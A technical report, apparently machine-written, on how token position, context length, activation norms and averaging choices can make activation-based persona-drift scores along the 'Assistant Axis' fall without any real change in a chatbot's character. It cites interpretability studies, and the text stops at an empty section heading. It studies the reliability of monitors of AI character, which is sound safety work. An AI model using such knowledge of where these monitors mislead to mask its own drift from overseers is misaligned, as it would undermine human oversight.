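# Context-length and position effects in activation measurements of persona drift

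## How a conversation is turned into a persona score

Persona drift is a chatbot's movement away from its usual character during a conversation. Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text one piece at a time. A model first trains on a vast body of writing and learns to imitate almost any kind of speaker. A second stage, called post-training, teaches it to play one speaker by default, a helpful AI system that researchers call the Assistant.

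Some researchers look for drift in what the model writes. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes drift in the model's writing as a gradual move away from the personality that the provider specified, and *ContextEcho* (2026) tests for it by putting a set of 25 identity probes to coding models during long working sessions. Other researchers measure the model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a number from this activity during each reply and plotted it turn by turn. The number fell in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, which they interpreted as the model leaving the Assistant character.

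Long conversations differ from short ones in more than what people say in them, and those other differences might also lower the persona score. To judge which ones could, we need to know how the score is calculated.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its architecture, the transformer, gives each token a vector (a list of several thousand numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Of the three models that Lu and colleagues studied, Qwen 3 32B has 64 layers and Llama 3.3 70B has 80. The third model is Gemma 2 27B.

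Each layer has two parts, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector without reference to the others. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

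A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds to it. This vector is called the residual stream. In this report, "activation" means the residual stream vector of one token at one chosen layer.

The model normalizes the residual stream vector before each block. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both cases the block receives a rescaled copy, while the residual stream itself keeps its original length. If every entry of an activation doubles, the next block computes the same result, but a researcher who measures the raw residual stream, as Lu and colleagues did, gets a number twice as large. A change in an activation's norm, or length, can therefore affect a persona score much more than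 it affects the model's computation.

The attention block is where the rest of the conversation comes in. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. For the current token, each head computes a query vector, and for that token and every earlier one it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of query and key (multiply matching entries, add up the results), divided by a constant, gives each token a score s. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

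aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. The weights must sum to one, so adding a token lowers the weights of the others. Three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with score 0 lowers the first weight to 0.61, even though the first token's score is still 2. When this happens to a fixed piece of early text as the context grows, it is called attention dilution.

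Apart from the rule that a token draws only on itself and what precedes it, nothing in the formula depends on the order of the tokens. Models supply order separately, through a position encoding. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma families use the rotary kind, which goes back to Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose that a pair turns by 10 degrees per position, and that a query and a key point the same way to begin with. Put the query at position 12 and the key at position 9, and the arrows have turned by 120 and 90 degrees, so 30 degrees separate them. Put them at positions 1,012 and 1,009 and the gap is again 30 degrees. In general, if R(m) stands for the rotation at position m,

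R(m)q · R(n)k = q · R(n − m)k

and only the distance n − m survives on the right-hand side. The rotation leaves the norm of the vectors unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes. It also leaves the values alone: *RoVE* (2026) points out that position affects how much weight a token gets, while the content that the head then copies from that token carries no mark of where it stood.

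With rotary encoding, shifting an entire conversation a thousand positions to the right would leave every attention score within it unchanged. But real conversations grow only at the end, so the opening gets farther from the reply with every exchange, while the user's latest message is about as close to the reply at turn 50 as it was at turn 1. Rotary encoding also doesn't remove all trace of absolute position from the activations. Attention averages over 20 tokens at position 20 and over 20,000 at position 20,000, and that difference alone can change the residual stream.

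### Building the Assistant Axis

A persona direction is a direction in activation space that researchers find by contrasting replies given in different characters. Lu and colleagues built one called the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default Assistant.

The researchers began with 275 human and nonhuman roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts, which are standing instructions that precede a conversation, telling the model to play it. They combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for the work of others. This produced 1,200 replies per role. A second model judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers discarded replies that did not sufficiently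 express the role. They then averaged the residual stream over all tokens in the remaining replies, using the model's middle layer for most of their analyses. This gave one vector per role, or two if the role had enough replies of both the full and the partial kind.

The default Assistant gave another 1,200 replies to the same questions, some with no system prompt and the rest with a bland one like "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the average activation over these replies minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles.

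There is decent evidence that this direction is related to character. Lu and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors, which finds the direction along which they differ most. Bards and ghosts were at one end of that direction, and evaluators and consultants were at the other. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in all three models (1 would mean that the two directions coincide). They also added a multiple of the axis to the activations while the model was writing. Pushing the model toward the Assistant end significantly reduced how often it gave harmful answers to prompts that had cast it as a villain. Models were more likely to invent a human name and a life story when pushed the other way.

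The interventions show that pushing activations along the axis changes the character. A persona score also assumes that every movement along the axis is a change of character, which does not follow. Activations carry much besides persona. Lu and colleagues found that the components of their persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 ordinary Assistant replies from a chat dataset. They suspect that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

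The model wrote every reply used to build the axis in answer to a single question, near the start of a context, with at most a system prompt and one message before it. The researchers then applied the axis to conversations of up to 15 turns, and they mention multi-turn conversations as a way for future work to elicit personas. The default and role-played replies were about equally close to the start, so subtracting one from the other probably removed any effect of position that they shared. The persona score can still vary with length, however. If activations move in some direction as the context grows, the score will change unless that direction is perpendicular to the axis, and nothing in the procedure ensures that it is.

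### Scoring a turn

The projection of an activation h onto a persona direction v is their dot product, h · v. A turn's score is the projection of the average activation over the tokens of the model's reply. On the Assistant Axis, a higher projection means more Assistant-like.

Three dimensions are enough for an example. Say that the default Assistant's average activation is (4, 1, 3), and that there are two roles, a poet at (1, 3, 0) and a ghost at (3, 1, 2). The roles average to (2, 2, 1), and the axis is

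v = (4, 1, 3) − (2, 2, 1) = (2, −1, 2)

The default Assistant projects to 2·4 − 1·1 + 2·3 = 13, and the average role projects to 4. The model then holds a conversation in which each reply is two tokens long.

| | First token | Second token | Average | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | (5, 0, 2) | (3, 2, 4) | (4, 1, 3) | 13 |
| Turn 10 | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 2) | 8 |

The score has fallen from 13 to 8, a little over halfway from the Assistant to the average role. Projecting each token first and then averaging gives the same score (9 and 7 average to 8) because the dot product is linear.

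Some researchers prefer a cosine score, which divides the projection by the norms of both vectors so that it depends only on the angle between them. Here v has length 3 and the two averages have norms of about 5.10 and 4.12, so the cosine score falls from 0.85 to 0.65. The activation has therefore turned away from the axis as well as shrunk. The order of averaging and dividing does matter for the cosine score, so a paper that reports one should state which it did first.

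The published curves also average across conversations. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of four domains, with a second language model playing the user. For each turn number, they averaged the reply activations over all the conversations that reached that turn, left out turns with fewer than ten conversations, and projected the result. Each point therefore describes a group of conversations, and that group can get smaller at later turns.

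### Three explanations of a falling score

We can't tell from the numbers (3, 2, 2) why the activation ended up there. There are three possible explanations, and much of the confusion about drift comes from not distinguishing them.

A *measurement artifact* is a change in the score with no matching change in the model's character. The model would respond to any question about itself or any harmful request just as it would have at turn 1, but its activations have shifted along the axis.

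A *generic length effect* is a change in the model's computation that any context of the same length would produce, regardless of content. It might occur because attention is spread over more tokens, or because the current token is farther from the start of the conversation.

A *character shift* is a change in how the model tends to behave that depends on what was said in the conversation. Most people think of this kind of change when they hear that a chatbot has drifted.

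An artifact is a change in the persona score without a matching change in the model's behavior, while a length effect is a change in the score caused by the length of the conversation. A change is both when length shifts the score but not the behavior. Length can also change what a model does, so it would be a mistake to subtract every length effect as noise.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems and inserted irrelevant tokens between the information and the question. When problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, were stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the relevant text word for word in 97% of cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Inserting 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered Claude 3.5's accuracy on the same exam by 67.6 points, but GPT-4o's by only 1 point.

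Refusing harmful requests is closer to character than exam accuracy is, and *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that refusal rates also shift when the context is padded. The study added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens to the context of LLM agents, using random tokens in some runs and relevant or irrelevant text in others. At the same lengths, some models refused more often and others less often. If a persona score fell in a model that also refused less often under padding, the score would reflect a real change that a developer would want to know about, but it would be wrong to attribute that change to the user's messages.

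The three candidate explanations are easiest to tell apart in a long, dull conversation, such as one in which a user spends 200 turns asking a chatbot to convert recipes from ounces to grams. If earlier falls in the score were character shifts caused by emotional disclosure or talk about machine consciousness, the score here should stay level and might even rise. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues describe, Qwen 3 32B began by playing an insider-trading broker, and a series of practical how-to questions brought its score back into the Assistant range.

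If a generic length effect lowers the score, the score should fall about as much in a dull conversation about recipes as in an equally long one about grief. The model's behavior may well change too, so that it answers a standard set of test questions differently at turn 200 than at turn 1. If the drop is an artifact of length, the score should fall in the same way, but the answers should not change. An artifact can also come from subject matter, for instance if sad or poetic vocabulary happens to lie toward the low end of the axis. In that case the score should stay the same in the recipe conversation, which therefore cannot be used to distinguish the artifact from a character shift.

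The closest Lu and colleagues come to this test is their set of coding conversations, in which the score fell slightly but stayed within the Assistant's range. This is evidence against a large effect of length over 15 turns of chat, but it is little evidence about the effect over 200 turns.

Research on long contexts doesn't settle what to expect either. Du and colleagues hid the irrelevant tokens from attention, so that only the distances remained, and still found a drop in performance, which suggests that length alone lowers performance, even in a dull conversation. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this. Liu placed a four-digit code in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked small models to retrieve it. When the code was surrounded by neutral filler such as random numbers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters retrieved it at least 96% of the time at every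 length from 8,000 tokens up. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was replaced with statements in the same format as the one giving the code, some of which gave a different value for it. Hiding the neutral filler, as Du and colleagues had done, lowered accuracy by 46 points at the longest setting, while leaving it visible didn't lower it at all. Liu concludes that hiding tokens creates long positional gaps that the model never encountered in training, so the resulting drop doesn't measure the effect of length.

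Liu's evidence is mixed, and it comes mostly from one synthetic task and from models of at most 3 billion parameters. On MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of blank space lowered the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text of that length lowered it only to 57.5%. By the definition above, most of the drop from blank space was therefore not a generic length effect, but an experimenter who tried only one kind of padding could easily mistake it for one.

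If a model stays in character through something like retrieval, Liu's results suggest that 200 turns of recipes should weaken its persona only a little, while a few messages telling the model it is someone else should weaken it a lot. But the analogy may not hold, because Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt in the multi-turn conversations, so the context contained no description of the Assistant for later messages to interfere with. At turn 1, those models stayed in character mostly because of their weights, which contain no passage of text to retrieve.

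## Ways a projection can change while the character stays the same

A persona score is a dot product, so it depends on the length of the activation as well as its direction. To separate the two, scale the persona direction to length one and call it u. If θ is the angle between u and the activation h, the score is

h · u = ‖h‖ cos θ

where ‖h‖ is the norm of the activation. An activation with norm 100 and cosine 0.4 has a score of 40. If the norm falls to 90 and the angle stays the same, the score falls to 36. On a plot, this looks just like a model that has kept its norm and turned away from the Assistant until its cosine is 0.36.

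When both change, the following identity splits the difference between them:

change in score = (average cosine × change in norm) + (average norm × change in cosine)

Each average is the mean of the values before and after. In the previous section's toy conversation, the norm fell from 5.10 to 4.12 and the cosine from 0.85 to 0.65. The score on the unit direction fell by 1.67. Of this apparent drift, 0.73 (44%) came from the smaller norm and 0.94 from the change in angle.

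A shrinking norm lowers a score only if the score is positive. At a cosine of −0.4, a fall in norm from 100 to 90 takes the score from −40 to −36, which looks more Assistant-like. A growing norm moves scores away from zero. If the norm rises from 100 to 110, a score of 40 becomes 44 and a score of −40 becomes −44. The same growth can therefore make one model look more Assistant-like and another less so.

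Projections onto the Assistant Axis are measured from the origin of activation space, which is not necessarily midway between the Assistant and the other roles. Researchers can subtract a constant from the scores so that the midpoint is zero, but this doesn't change the differences between scores. If they subtract 50, a rise from 40 to 44 becomes a rise from −10 to −6.

A change in norm also looks more serious when the scores are further from the origin. Suppose the default Assistant scores 40 and the average role scores 28. A 10% loss of norm takes the Assistant to 36, a third of the way to the average role. If the scores were 140 and 128, the gap would still be 12 points, but the same 10% loss would take the Assistant to 126, below the average role.

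This matters for interventions too. Lu and colleagues tried to keep models in character with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the projection and corrects any activation that falls below it:

h ← h − u · min(h · u − τ, 0)

They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in the replies they had used to map the personas. If τ were 38, an activation whose projection fell from 40 to 36 would be pushed 2 toward the Assistant, even if the activation had only shrunk and not changed direction.

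### What a change of norm does to the next block

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes how normalization before each block changes a vector. RMSNorm keeps the vector's direction and sets its length to √d, where d is the number of entries. LayerNorm first removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1), then does the same. With 4,096 entries, a vector has length 64 after this step, whether its norm was 90 or 100. The model then multiplies each entry by its own learned constant, which is the same for every token. In Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation of the norms was about 26% of their mean before normalization and 2% after it.

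So if we multiply an activation by a positive number c, the next block's output b stays the same. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes this very slightly inexact.) But the model adds b to the raw residual stream, where the rescaling is still present:

without rescaling: h + b

with rescaling: ch + b

The larger c is, the less b changes the activation's direction. For example, if b has norm 20 and is perpendicular to h, adding b turns an activation of norm 100 by 11.3 degrees, one of norm 200 by 5.7 degrees, and one of norm 90 by 12.5 degrees.

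A pure change of norm therefore also alters the direction that later layers receive. Qwen 3 32B has 32 layers after the middle one, and small differences could build up or cancel out over them. The immediate effect on direction is much smaller than the effect on the persona score, though. Losing 10% of the norm lowers the score by 10%, but in this example it turns the stream only 1.2 degrees more than the block would have turned it anyway.

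### A mean activation that moves with position

A change of norm multiplies the score. Position can also add something to it. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at position t of text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

The first part, μ, is the mean activation over all texts and positions. The second, pos(t), is the mean at position t over all texts, minus μ. The third, ctx(c), is the mean over all positions in text c, minus μ. The last part is whatever remains. Statisticians use the same split, called two-way analysis of variance, to separate the effects of two factors.

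Since the dot product is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score = μ · u + pos(t) · u + ctx(c) · u + resid(c, t) · u

The second term doesn't depend on c, so it moves every conversation's score by the same amount at a given position. If pos(t) has length 20 at the 10,000th token and a cosine of −0.2 with the persona direction, it takes 4 points off every score there. A coding conversation goes from 42 to 38 and an emotional one from 34 to 30. Each appears to have drifted, but the gap between them is still 8. We can therefore ignore this term when comparing two conversations at the same position, but not when comparing a conversation with its own beginning.

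*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) attributes the traces of absolute position that survive rotary encoding to two sources. One is the sum in the denominator of the softmax, which has more terms at later positions. How much this matters depends on how quickly attention falls off with distance. If each step back halves a token's contribution, the sum is 1 at the first token, 1.5 at the second and 1.75 at the third, and by the tenth it is within about 0.1% of its limit of 2. If attention did not fall off at all, the sum would keep growing and every weight would halve each time the context doubled.

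The other source is the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same in every text that begins with that token. Later tokens attend to it heavily and copy from it.

Ruscio and colleagues found that traces of absolute position in attention were about as strong on random tokens as on natural text, as we'd expect of an effect that doesn't depend on content. But the traces were mostly in the first five tokens and were small beyond the first 25. Their main tests used texts of 256 tokens. If position had no other effect, it could hardly explain a decline between turn 5 and turn 15 of a chat, which may be thousands of tokens in.

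Activations seem to retain position for longer than that. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, trained variants of a model with 1.1 billion parameters on contexts of 2,048 tokens and averaged their activations at each position. After the first layer, only the first few positions had distinct averages, but several layers later all positions did. The information apparently spreads from the opening tokens. In the variant with rotary encoding and full attention, removing the position-specific part of the first four tokens from the attention computation changed the position averages beyond token 256 so much that their cosine similarity with the originals was only 0.17. The similarity was 0.99 when the researchers did the same to tokens 4 to 256.

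How far this moves a persona score depends on the size of pos(t) and its overlap with the persona direction. Song and Zhong measured the size of pos(t) relative to activations with μ subtracted. It was around 80% in GPT-2, an older model that adds a learned position vector to its input, and between 7% and 21% in Llama 2, which uses rotary encoding. They also measured the cosine similarity between the position parts and the context parts, which cluster by topic. In GPT-2 it was 0.04 to 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for random directions. They describe the two parts as nearly orthogonal, which fits GPT-2 well, but the figures for Llama 2 were 0.19 to 0.32. Because topic is different from persona, these results don't tell us the overlap with the Assistant Axis, but they do mean we shouldn't assume it is zero in a modern model.

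The position term need not fall steadily, either. Song and Zhong found that pos(t) traces a smooth curve, often a spiral, and a spiral projected onto a line goes up and down. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they filled a context of about 131,000 tokens with 64 copies of one block. Activations at the same point in different copies differed, more so in later layers, but the difference did not grow steadily with distance. They attribute this to rotary encoding, but if each copy could attend only to itself, rotation alone should have left the copies identical. If later copies could attend to earlier ones, they had more context as well as later positions. Whatever the cause, removing a straight-line trend from a persona curve may not remove the effect of position.

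### What each correction removes

The table shows four ways an activation with norm 100 and a score of 40 can change. The last column shows the result of subtracting pos(t), estimated from other texts, before projecting.

| Change | Projection | Cosine score | Projection without pos(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Norm falls by 10% in this conversation only | 36 | 0.40 | 36 |
| This conversation adds a part perpendicular to the axis, raising the norm to 110 | 40 | 0.36 | 40 |
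| pos(t) moves all texts 4 points down the axis | 36 | 0.37 | 40 |
| The content of this conversation moves it 4 points down the axis | 36 | 0.37 | 36 |

The cosine score corrects for uniform changes in the activation's length, but it can fall when the raw projection doesn't. If the activation gains a component unrelated to persona, its norm rises and its cosine falls, while its projection stays the same. A drop in both scores doesn't prove that the character shifted, because pos(t) moving along the axis can also lower both.

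A reply's cosine score also depends on whether the researcher averages the token activations before or after computing the cosine. Suppose two activations of length one each have a cosine of 0.4 with the axis, and their components perpendicular to the axis are opposite. The average of the two cosines is 0.4, but the average of the two vectors has a cosine of 1 because the perpendicular components cancel. Cancellation is less complete across real tokens, but a long reply allows more of it than a short one, so the cosine of a reply's average activation can fall simply because the replies get shorter.

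Scaling each token's activation to length one before averaging avoids this and prevents a few huge activations from dominating the average. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that the norm of the first token in Llama 3.1 8B peaks at 310 times that of other tokens. They measured how much activations differ from layer to layer, compared with a theoretical reference value. With plain averaging, Gemma 3 12B was 17% above the reference, the only one of 16 models to exceed it. When they normalized each token first, it was 34% below. The first token of a conversation isn't part of any reply, so it doesn't enter a persona score directly, but an unusually large token within a reply would distort the average in the same way. The drawbacks of normalizing are that every token then counts equally, including commas and list markers, and that it doesn't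 remove pos(t).

Researchers can remove pos(t) by estimating it and subtracting it from each token's value before averaging over the reply. Dong and colleagues estimated their position averages from 32,000 texts of equal token length. If the lengths differed, the averages at late positions would come from a different set of texts than those at early positions. The subtraction also removes part of any shrinkage that all texts share. Suppose every activation at some late position is 10% shorter than at the start, so that the average text's projection falls from 30 to 27 and our conversation's falls from 40 to 36. Adding back the 3 points that the average text lost gives 39. The missing point is 10% of the original 10-point gap between our conversation and the average text, and subtracting a common mean cannot recover it.

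The choice of texts used to estimate pos(t) matters as much as the formula. If researchers use the conversations they are studying, any drift those conversations share becomes part of pos(t), and subtracting pos(t) removes it. Encyclopedia articles avoid this problem but lack the alternating turns of a chat. Repetitive filler has effects of its own. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) compared a model's behavior at about 4,000, 143,000 and 259,000 tokens of context and reported drift, but in a note added in revision it attributes the result to the repetitive padding and cautions against treating it as a general effect of context length. Researchers also cannot estimate pos(t) on short texts and extrapolate to longer ones. When Dong and colleagues ran their models on texts of 8,192 tokens, four times the length used in training, the position averages of most variants changed rapidly beyond the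 training length.

Standardizing a score means subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s:

z = (score − m) / s

The effect of standardizing depends on where the mean m and standard deviation s come from. If they come from a fixed set of short conversations, standardizing only changes the units. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 36 becomes −2 whether the drop came from norm, position or character. This only helps when comparing models whose activations differ greatly in size. If researchers compute m and s afresh at every turn, they remove whatever the conversations have in common at that turn. If all the scores fall by 4 points, the mean also falls by 4 and every z stays the same, even if all the models had really left the Assistant character. Researchers can then use z only to rank conversations within a turn.

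### Errors of averaging

A turn's score is an average over its tokens, so it can change when the mix of tokens changes. If every reply opens with one token that projects to −200 and all other tokens project to 40, a 10-token reply scores 16 and a 40-token reply scores 34. A model whose replies got shorter over a conversation would then appear to drift, even though the projection for each kind of token had not changed. Format can have the same effect. If tokens in bulleted lists project to 44 and tokens in running prose to 36, a reply made of equal parts scores 40, and the score drops to 36 when the lists disappear. A model may drop lists because a grieving user doesn't want them, which a good Assistant would do even on the first turn, though one could argue that giving up lists is itself a small change of character.

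An average over several conversations depends on whether each reply or each token counts as one observation. Suppose two conversations have replies at the same turn, one with 400 tokens and a score of 42, the other with 100 tokens and a score of 32. The average is 37 if each reply counts once, but 40 if each token counts once, because the longer reply then has four times the weight.

Plots of persona drift usually have the turn number on the horizontal axis, while pos(t) depends on tokens. Suppose that position lowers the score by 1 point per 2,000 tokens. At turn 10, a coding conversation with 800 tokens per turn has reached 8,000 tokens and lost 4 points, while a therapy-like conversation with 200 tokens per turn has reached 2,000 tokens and lost 1 point. The 3-point difference comes only from the length of the turns. Subtracting an average for each turn number wouldn't remove it, so the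 correction has to use token positions. The bias can also hide a real difference. In this example it lowers the coding conversation's score more, so position could not explain a lower score in the therapy-like conversation.

Finally, conversations differ in length, and the differences aren't random. *SPASM*, a system for simulating conversations between language models (Luo and Laban, 2026), stops a conversation when a detector finds signs of closure, such as thanks or a goodbye, or when it reaches a limit of 25 turns per speaker. Real users behave similarly. Someone whose spreadsheet now works says thank you and leaves, while someone who is lonely may stay.

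Suppose 80 practical conversations hold steady at a score of 42 and 20 emotional ones hold steady at 32, so the average at turn 1 is 40. If 60 of the practical conversations have ended by turn 15 and all of the emotional ones continue, the average falls to 37 even though no conversation's score has changed. Lu and colleagues plotted each domain separately, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since each domain combined five kinds of user with 20 topics apiece. They also dropped turns with fewer than ten conversations, which doesn't correct for which conversations remain. It does limit noise, though the standard error with ten conversations is still about three times that with 100.

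One remedy is to plot only the conversations that reach the last turn. Another is to average the change from each turn to the next across all conversations that include both turns. In the example above, both methods correctly give a flat line. But neither method estimates how a conversation that ended at turn 6 would have scored at turn 15. If the model would have stayed in character in the conversations that users left early, even a corrected curve will overstate how much a typical conversation would drift if it continued.

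## Measured effects of token position and context length on activations and probes

Researchers have documented well that activation norms increase greatly from one layer to the next. Far fewer have checked whether activations also change across a text, from token to token or from turn 1 to turn 15, although only this kind of change could be mistaken for persona drift.

### Norms by layer, position and turn

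Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the residual stream's norm should grow across layers because every layer adds its output to the stream. They measured norms in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems and found rapid growth, as expected. The layers' own outputs grew more slowly, so each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle of the model. Ferrando and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Turner with observing in 2023 that the growth is exponential in several models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports growth by factors of 3.1 for GPT-J, 3.7 for Pythia and 8.8 for Llama over the five layers examined.

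The growth in activation norms across layers can't make a persona score fall during a conversation, because researchers read the score from the same layer at every turn. It does make raw scores hard to compare between layers. Raw scores are just as hard to compare between models, because their norms differ too. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports mean norms of 39.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, 783.2 in Qwen 3 8B and 22.7 in Mistral 7B, each at a late layer. A 5-point fall in projection is 22% of the mean norm in the Mistral model and less than 1% in the Qwen model.

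There is little direct evidence on how activation norms change with position or turn. Nobody seems to have published a plot of norm against position over thousands of tokens for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B, the models whose persona scores Lu and colleagues plotted. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who checked norms in their three smaller models at every second turn from 1 to 15. They report no monotonic trend that could plausibly explain their results, but they leave the numbers to a data release. A steep, steady decline over 15 turns is therefore unlikely in those models, but a decline of a few percent, or a rise followed by a fall, is still possible.

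Their data could settle this. The norms varied by about 10% of their mean, and each turn had 600 activations, so the standard error of each turn's average should be around 0.4%, small enough that even a 2% change would be visible.

Some indirect evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (2024) trained them on the Gemma 2 models. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error for the residual stream rose quickly over the first few tokens, then gradually leveled off. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also found later tokens harder to reconstruct and suggests that their activations contain more features. The error might instead rise because the activations grow in norm, and the error alone can't distinguish the two explanations. In either case,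 the leveling off suggests that position matters most near the start of a text.

### The first token

The largest measured effect of position is on the norm of the first token. Gahtan and colleagues compared this norm with that of the other tokens in 16 models and recorded the layer where the ratio peaked. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio peaks at 310 in layer 2. The table's last three columns show how far their measure of differences between layers fell below its reference value under three ways of combining tokens.

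| Model | Peak norm ratio | Plain average | Second token only | Tokens normalized, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 310 | 24% | 41% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | 203 | 21% | 33% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11 | −17% (above) | 42% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.4 | 41% | 16% | 44% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.5 | 41% | 35% | 41% |

The models look very different under the plain average but nearly agree when tokens are normalized, so much of the apparent difference came from a few huge activations. The second-token column is harder to interpret because Gahtan and colleagues excluded the first token by measuring only the second, which also discards the rest of the text. The Qwen model's figure moved by 25 points even though it has no enormous first-token activation to exclude.

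Ruscio and colleagues put the ratio at about 14 for Mistral 7B, compared with 203 in the table. The two figures are compatible because the first token's norm reaches 265 by layer 5 and then hardly changes for many layers, while other tokens' norms keep growing. Sun and colleagues found an average norm of 22.7 at layer 28 in the chat version of Mistral, which implies a ratio of roughly 12 to 14. Researchers who quote one of these ratios should therefore say which layer it comes from.

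The first token doesn't enter a persona score directly, but it would distort an average taken over the whole conversation. Suppose the first token projects to −1,000 and every other token to 40. The average is 29.6 over 100 tokens and 39.9 over 10,000, so the model appears to become more Assistant-like as the text grows. If the first token projected to +1,000, the model would appear to become less Assistant-like.

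Researchers commonly exclude special tokens, which mark the start or end of a text or fill empty space. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope* did this, while *Qwen Scope* filtered activations by size. *Qwen Scope* didn't specify its cutoff, so the 2026 study tested 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. A size filter also catches huge activations in the middle of a text.

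Excluding the first token from an average doesn't remove its influence on the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that replacing first-token activations with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions unusually badly at the layers where these activations are large, even though the reconstructions were relatively accurate. Later tokens apparently depend on this activation. The activation itself can't drift, because nothing precedes the first token, but how much later tokens depend on it can change.

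### Reading position from an activation

A probe is a small, often linear model that researchers train to predict something from an activation. If a probe can predict a token's position, the activation contains information about position.

Puvvada, Ladhak and colleagues (2025), in *SWAN-GPT*, trained several probes to predict token position in a model with no position encoding, which has to infer order from the rule that each token sees only what precedes it. The model had trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, and the researchers ran it on texts of 2,048. They trained each probe on tokens from a different stretch of the text. The probes predicted well even outside their own stretch up to position 1,024, but all of them failed beyond that point. Since the probes were trained on different ranges, the common point of failure must come from the model's activations. This matches the position averages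 of Dong and colleagues, most of which also changed rapidly beyond the trained length.

The researchers also built a hybrid model in which some layers have no position encoding and the others use rotary encoding with attention limited to a 512-token window. Probes found little information about position in this model at any point in the text. The probing experiment didn't include an ordinary rotary model, though such a model's predictions also got sharply worse after token 1,024.

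*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports that probes recovered position poorly from rotary models. On texts of 512 tokens, they explained 6% to 32% of the variance in position, depending on the layer, compared with up to 99% in the early layers of a similar model with absolute position encoding. These models were encoders, in which every token attends to the whole text. Probes might do better on chat models, where tokens can't attend to later ones, because that restriction itself provides information about position.

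Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, probed backward-looking models with 665 million parameters. They gave each model a list of 20 objects in boxes and trained a linear probe to predict an item's place in the list. The probe was 94.8% accurate with rotary encoding in every layer and 82.7% accurate with a hybrid design like that of Puvvada and colleagues. Place in a list is different from token position, but the result shows that rotary models encode order in a form that a linear probe can detect.

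Findings may not carry over from one model family to another, because models differ in how they encode position. Enouen and Galhotra note that Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 use rotary encoding in every layer, although half of Gemma 2's layers attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 vary the encoding between layers.

Ruscio and colleagues removed the direction that best predicts position from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, and the trace of absolute position in attention shrank by only 3%. They conclude that the residual stream spreads this information over many directions. Subtracting the average activation at each position, as in the previous section, doesn't require the information to lie in a single direction.

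None of these accuracies measures how far position moves a persona score. If every activation has norm 100 and position contributes a consistent component of length 1, a probe might predict position almost perfectly, even though that component could move the score by no more than 1 point. Measuring the effect on the Assistant Axis would require projecting the position averages onto it.

### Thirty personas over 15 turns

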